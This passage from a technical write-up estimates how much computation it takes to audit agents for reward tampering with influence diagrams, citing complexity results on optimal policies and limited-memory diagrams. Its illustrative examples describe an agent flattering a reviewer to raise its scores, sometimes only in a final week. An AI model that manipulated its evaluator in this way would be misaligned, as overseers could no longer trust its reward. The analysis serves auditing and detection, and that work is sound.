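These counts do not measure how much reward comes through the evaluator. In an invented linear example, the equations are S_(t+1) = 0.8S_t + 0.1Z_t and Z_(t+1) = 0.2S_t + 0.9Z_t, and the final reward is S_T + Z_T. The action adds 0.8 to S_1 and 0.2 to Z_1. We can calculate its total effect by keeping two running totals, one for all paths that have reached S and one for those that have reached Z.

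| Steps | Number of paths | Total at S | Total at Z | Effect on reward | Part that avoids the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.562 | 0.438 | 1 | 0.512 |

Each new pair of totals takes four multiplications, however many paths there are, because a path's later contribution depends on the node it has reached and not on how it got there. Running the same calculation with Z held at zero gives the last column. After three steps, one path in eight avoids the evaluator, but it carries 51.2 per cent of the effect. After 20 steps, one path in a million avoids the evaluator, and it carries 1.2 per cent.

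If the functions are not linear, we can keep a running list of probabilities instead. Suppose the work has 100 possible states and the evaluator has 10, which makes 1,000 combinations. Each combination might lead to any of the 1,000 at the next step, so updating the list takes at most a million multiplications. Twenty steps take at most 20 million, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

### Running the baseline alongside

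For the total effect, we can do this calculation once for the new action and once for the baseline, then subtract. For the evaluator-mediated effect, we have to track the new work, the baseline work and the baseline evaluator together, because under the wide cut the new work is paired with an evaluator that has been reacting to the baseline work. This makes 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 combinations instead of 1,000, so in the worst case each step takes 10 billion multiplications instead of a million.

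Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022) give a general limit on this growth in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*. Standard algorithms divide a diagram's variables into overlapping groups and make a table for each group. The diagram's treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group when the division keeps that group as small as possible. They prove that if a diagram has treewidth w, a model that runs an actual and an imagined world together has treewidth at most 2w + 1. The largest group at most doubles, from w + 1 variables to 2(w + 1), so the number of entries in its table is at most squared. For N worlds, the treewidth is at most N(w + 1) − 1.

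In random networks of 50 to 300 variables, Han and colleagues found that adding the imagined world always less than doubled the width, and often increased it much less than that. Their basic bound applies to worlds that share only their random terms, but the wide cut also needs arrows from the baseline evaluator to the new work. Han and colleagues also extend the bound to some networks with arrows between worlds. The calculation requires a fully specified model, including the distribution of the random terms, which experiments may not be able to supply.

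A longer diagram does not necessarily have a larger treewidth. If each step depends only on the one before and the agent's policy is fixed, adding steps adds more groups of variables of the same size. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### When sampling is enough

A simulator avoids the table of 100,000 combinations because each simulated run stores only the current values of the new work, the baseline work and the baseline evaluator. We run the simulation many times and average the rewards. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 independent runs has a standard error of 0.01, regardless of the number of possible states. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

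Sampling works well if we can load the baseline evaluator into the simulation, have decided how random events in one run correspond to those in the other, and want to know about fairly common behaviour. It is less reliable for rare tampering. If an agent tampers in one run in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 runs will contain no tampering about 90 per cent of the time. The sample average could then miss a rare but large gain.

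Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective in a recommendation simulation, where every version of the objective added less than 15 per cent to training time. This is encouraging, but it is one small case in which the users' preferences fit in a table of 100 numbers and each recommender was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 100 units. Keeping a second version of such a table takes little computation. If the evaluator were a large language model, a policy baseline could require at least one extra run of the agent and evaluator for every scored run, so the overhead could reach 100 per cent or more.

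### Finding the best policy

When we audit a trained agent, we can use the policy it already has. But the definition of a control incentive refers to optimal policies, so we may have to search for an optimal policy to find out what a perfectly optimising agent would do.

Finding the agent's best actions is fairly easy if the agent can see the full state, including the evaluator's. We start at the last step, find the best action in each state, and record its expected reward. We then use those values to find the best actions one step earlier, and repeat until we reach the first step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) note in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this method takes polynomial time, meaning that the time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

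Our agent cannot see how generous the reviewer is and has to infer it from past scores, so its best action may depend on everything it has seen. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the best policy is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any complete problem in either class.

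The PSPACE result applies to processes with a finite number of steps and does not restrict how the policy is written down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* studies the same kind of process but allows only policies with a short description. Finding the best short policy is still hard, and so is calculating the expected reward of a given one.

The amount of computation also depends on how we describe the states. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million possible states, so a method that is fast relative to the number of states may be slow relative to the number of variables. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, a compact enough description can make it provably impossible to compute the best policy in polynomial time.

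### Agents with limited memory

Traditional influence diagrams assume that an agent remembers all its earlier observations and decisions. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) introduces limited-memory influence diagrams, which drop this assumption and let each decision depend only on the nodes with arrows into it. Our weekly diagram is an example, because the agent's decision in week 3 depends only on the report and score from week 2.

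Limiting memory reduces the number of policies, but the best one can still be hard to find. In *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) prove that deciding whether any policy has an expected utility above a given value is NP-complete, even if the diagram has a treewidth of 2, no variable has more than three states, and there are no cycles when we ignore the direction of the arrows.

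An earlier version of the paper, by Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), illustrates this kind of diagram with a game. Several people take turns adding a ball to an urn or removing one, and want it to end up empty. Each sits in a separate room and cannot see the urn or the others' choices. Removing a ball from an empty urn puts in two balls, and adding one to an urn that holds two has no effect. The unrolled diagram is a simple chain, but such chains are hard to solve in general because no one can correct an earlier choice after seeing its result. An agent that submits reports without seeing any scores faces a similar problem.

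Approximation does not always help. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (Mauá and colleagues, 2012) proves that if variables may have any number of states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a modest fraction of the best possible reward unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. This holds even when the treewidth stays below a fixed number as the diagram grows. If both the treewidth and the number of states per variable are bounded, an algorithm can get as close to the best reward as we like, in time polynomial in the size of the diagram and the precision we ask for.

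Fox and colleagues show that finding a policy that beats a given reward, when the policies of any other agents are fixed, is NP-complete if the treewidth is bounded. Without that bound the problem is harder, because even checking a proposed policy requires a difficult probability calculation. They conclude that the problem is generally tractable only if calculating probabilities is easy and the number of decisions is bounded by a constant. Each decision that unrolling adds to a diagram makes the second condition harder to meet.

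These results describe the worst cases, and many actual diagrams are easier to solve. Mauá and colleagues' algorithm discards a partial policy when another is at least as good in every respect. It found exact solutions for some random diagrams with up to 150 variables and 10^64 possible policies, although its worst-case running time is exponential.

### Improving one decision at a time

Lauritzen and Nilsson suggest a faster method called single policy updating. We start with some rule for every decision, improve one rule at a time while keeping the others fixed, and stop when changing any single rule no longer helps. They illustrate it with a farmer who keeps a pig for four months. A vet tests the pig in each of the first three months and can give it an injection for 100 kroner. A healthy pig sells for 1,000 kroner and a sick one for 300. The farmer keeps no records, so each decision depends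 only on that month's test result.

If the farmer decides at random, the average return is 644 kroner. Improving the rule for the third month raises it to 667, improving the second raises it to 690, and improving the first raises it to 727. In this case, 727 is the highest return possible without records.

In other cases, the method can stop too early. Suppose an agent gains 5 points if it flatters a reviewer two weeks in a row, but loses 1 point for each flattering message. Flattering her in both weeks gains 3 points overall, and flattering her in only one loses 1. If we start from a policy of no flattery, changing either week alone makes the result worse, so the method stops and misses the profitable tampering. If we start from random choices, the method finds it here, because there is an even chance that the agent also flatters her in the other week. Lauritzen and Nilsson say that a random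 start is typically an advantage.

They also show how to limit how far the method's policy might fall short of the best one. In some diagrams, which they call soluble, solving the decisions one at a time is sure to find the best policy. They make the pig diagram soluble by letting the farmer see information that would normally be hidden, such as whether the pig was ill the month before. The best return with this extra information is 732 kroner, so no policy without it can earn more. An auditor could use the same approach to put an upper limit on the reward an agent could get.

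### What halving the time step does

The table compares 20 steps with 40 steps that cover the same period. The figures for the two effects are worst cases for 100 work states and 10 evaluator states. The last two rows count policies for an agent that makes yes-or-no decisions without observing anything.

| Task | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a path in our weekly diagram | 195 arrows | 395 arrows |
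| List the paths in the template with S and Z | 1,048,576 paths | 1.1 trillion paths |
| Calculate the reward under one action | 20 million multiplications | 40 million multiplications |
| Calculate the reward with the evaluator at baseline | 200 billion multiplications | 400 billion multiplications |
| Find the best policy, with 20 decisions in both cases | 1,048,576 policies | 1,048,576 policies |
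| Find the best policy, with a decision at every step | 1,048,576 policies | 1.1 trillion policies |

Halving the step therefore doubles both the computation needed to calculate an effect and the time each simulated run takes. If only the analyst's step changes, the number of policies stays the same, although scoring each one takes longer. If the agent also decides twice as often, the number of policies is squared. For an agent that remembers everything, the number grows even faster, because each decision can depend on a longer history.

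Shorter steps can also require more states. Suppose the agent submits a report every day and the reviewer reacts to each one a week later. Each state in a daily diagram must then include the quality of seven reports. If quality has ten possible levels, there are 10 million possible states. If the agent submits only one report a week, each state needs only that report's quality and the number of days since it arrived, so there are 70 possible states.

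### Cheaper diagrams

We can remove some arrows without any loss. Lauritzen and Nilsson give a test for information that cannot improve a decision once the agent knows everything else it observes when making it. In the urn game, if people could see the urn before choosing, knowing the previous person's choice would not help them. Similarly, an agent that could see the reviewer's current state and its own latest report might not need older reports. When the reviewer's state is hidden, old scores remain useful evidence about it, so we usually have to keep the arrows from them.

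Repeating a two-step template means we don't have to store separate rules for every step, but the computer usually still has to apply the rules at each one. One exception is the linear example with S and Z, where we can repeatedly square the matrix of coefficients. The first squaring gives the effects over two steps, the second over four, and the tenth over 1,024. With 1,000 combinations of states, a single squaring could take a billion multiplications, so this method would be worthwhile only for extremely long diagrams.

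A template assumes that its rules never change. If it also repeats the agent's policy, it can rule out good strategies. Fox and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which a driver earns 0 for taking the first exit from a motorway, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither. A driver who can tell the exits apart earns 4. A driver who must use the same rule at both exits does best by leaving with probability 1/3 at each, which earns 4/3 on average. In a tampering analysis, a repeated policy could not represent an agent that works honestly for months and flatters the reviewer only in the final week, unless the agent can tell which week it is.

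Limiting the agent's memory can save much more computation. Suppose each week has four possible results, depending on whether the report was strong and whether the score was high. By week 11, an agent that remembers every result must plan for 4^10, or 1,048,576, histories, while one that remembers only the last week plans for four. Khaled and Hansen (2013) explain in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* that limiting memory makes a strategy easier to find but somewhat lower in quality.

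The loss can be small. With complete records, the pig farmer could earn 729 kroner, only 2 more than without them. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that with weekly or daily examinations, the calculation with complete records would become too complex to be practical, while the largest group of variables without them would stay the same size. But memory can matter a lot to an agent that is learning how to influence someone. In the earlier example with two kinds of praise, an agent without memory would gain only 2.5 points instead of 4.5, so an audit that modelled the agent as forgetful would underestimate what it could gain from the reviewer.

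We can also use short steps only where we need them. Suppose engineers retrain a reward model four times in a 52-week year. Using daily steps in the four weeks with a retraining and weekly steps in the other 48 gives 28 + 48 = 76 steps, instead of 364. We then need separate daily and weekly rules that agree, and we have to know in advance when the evaluator might change. To check for changes at other times, we can divide a few ordinary weeks into days, which adds only six steps for each.
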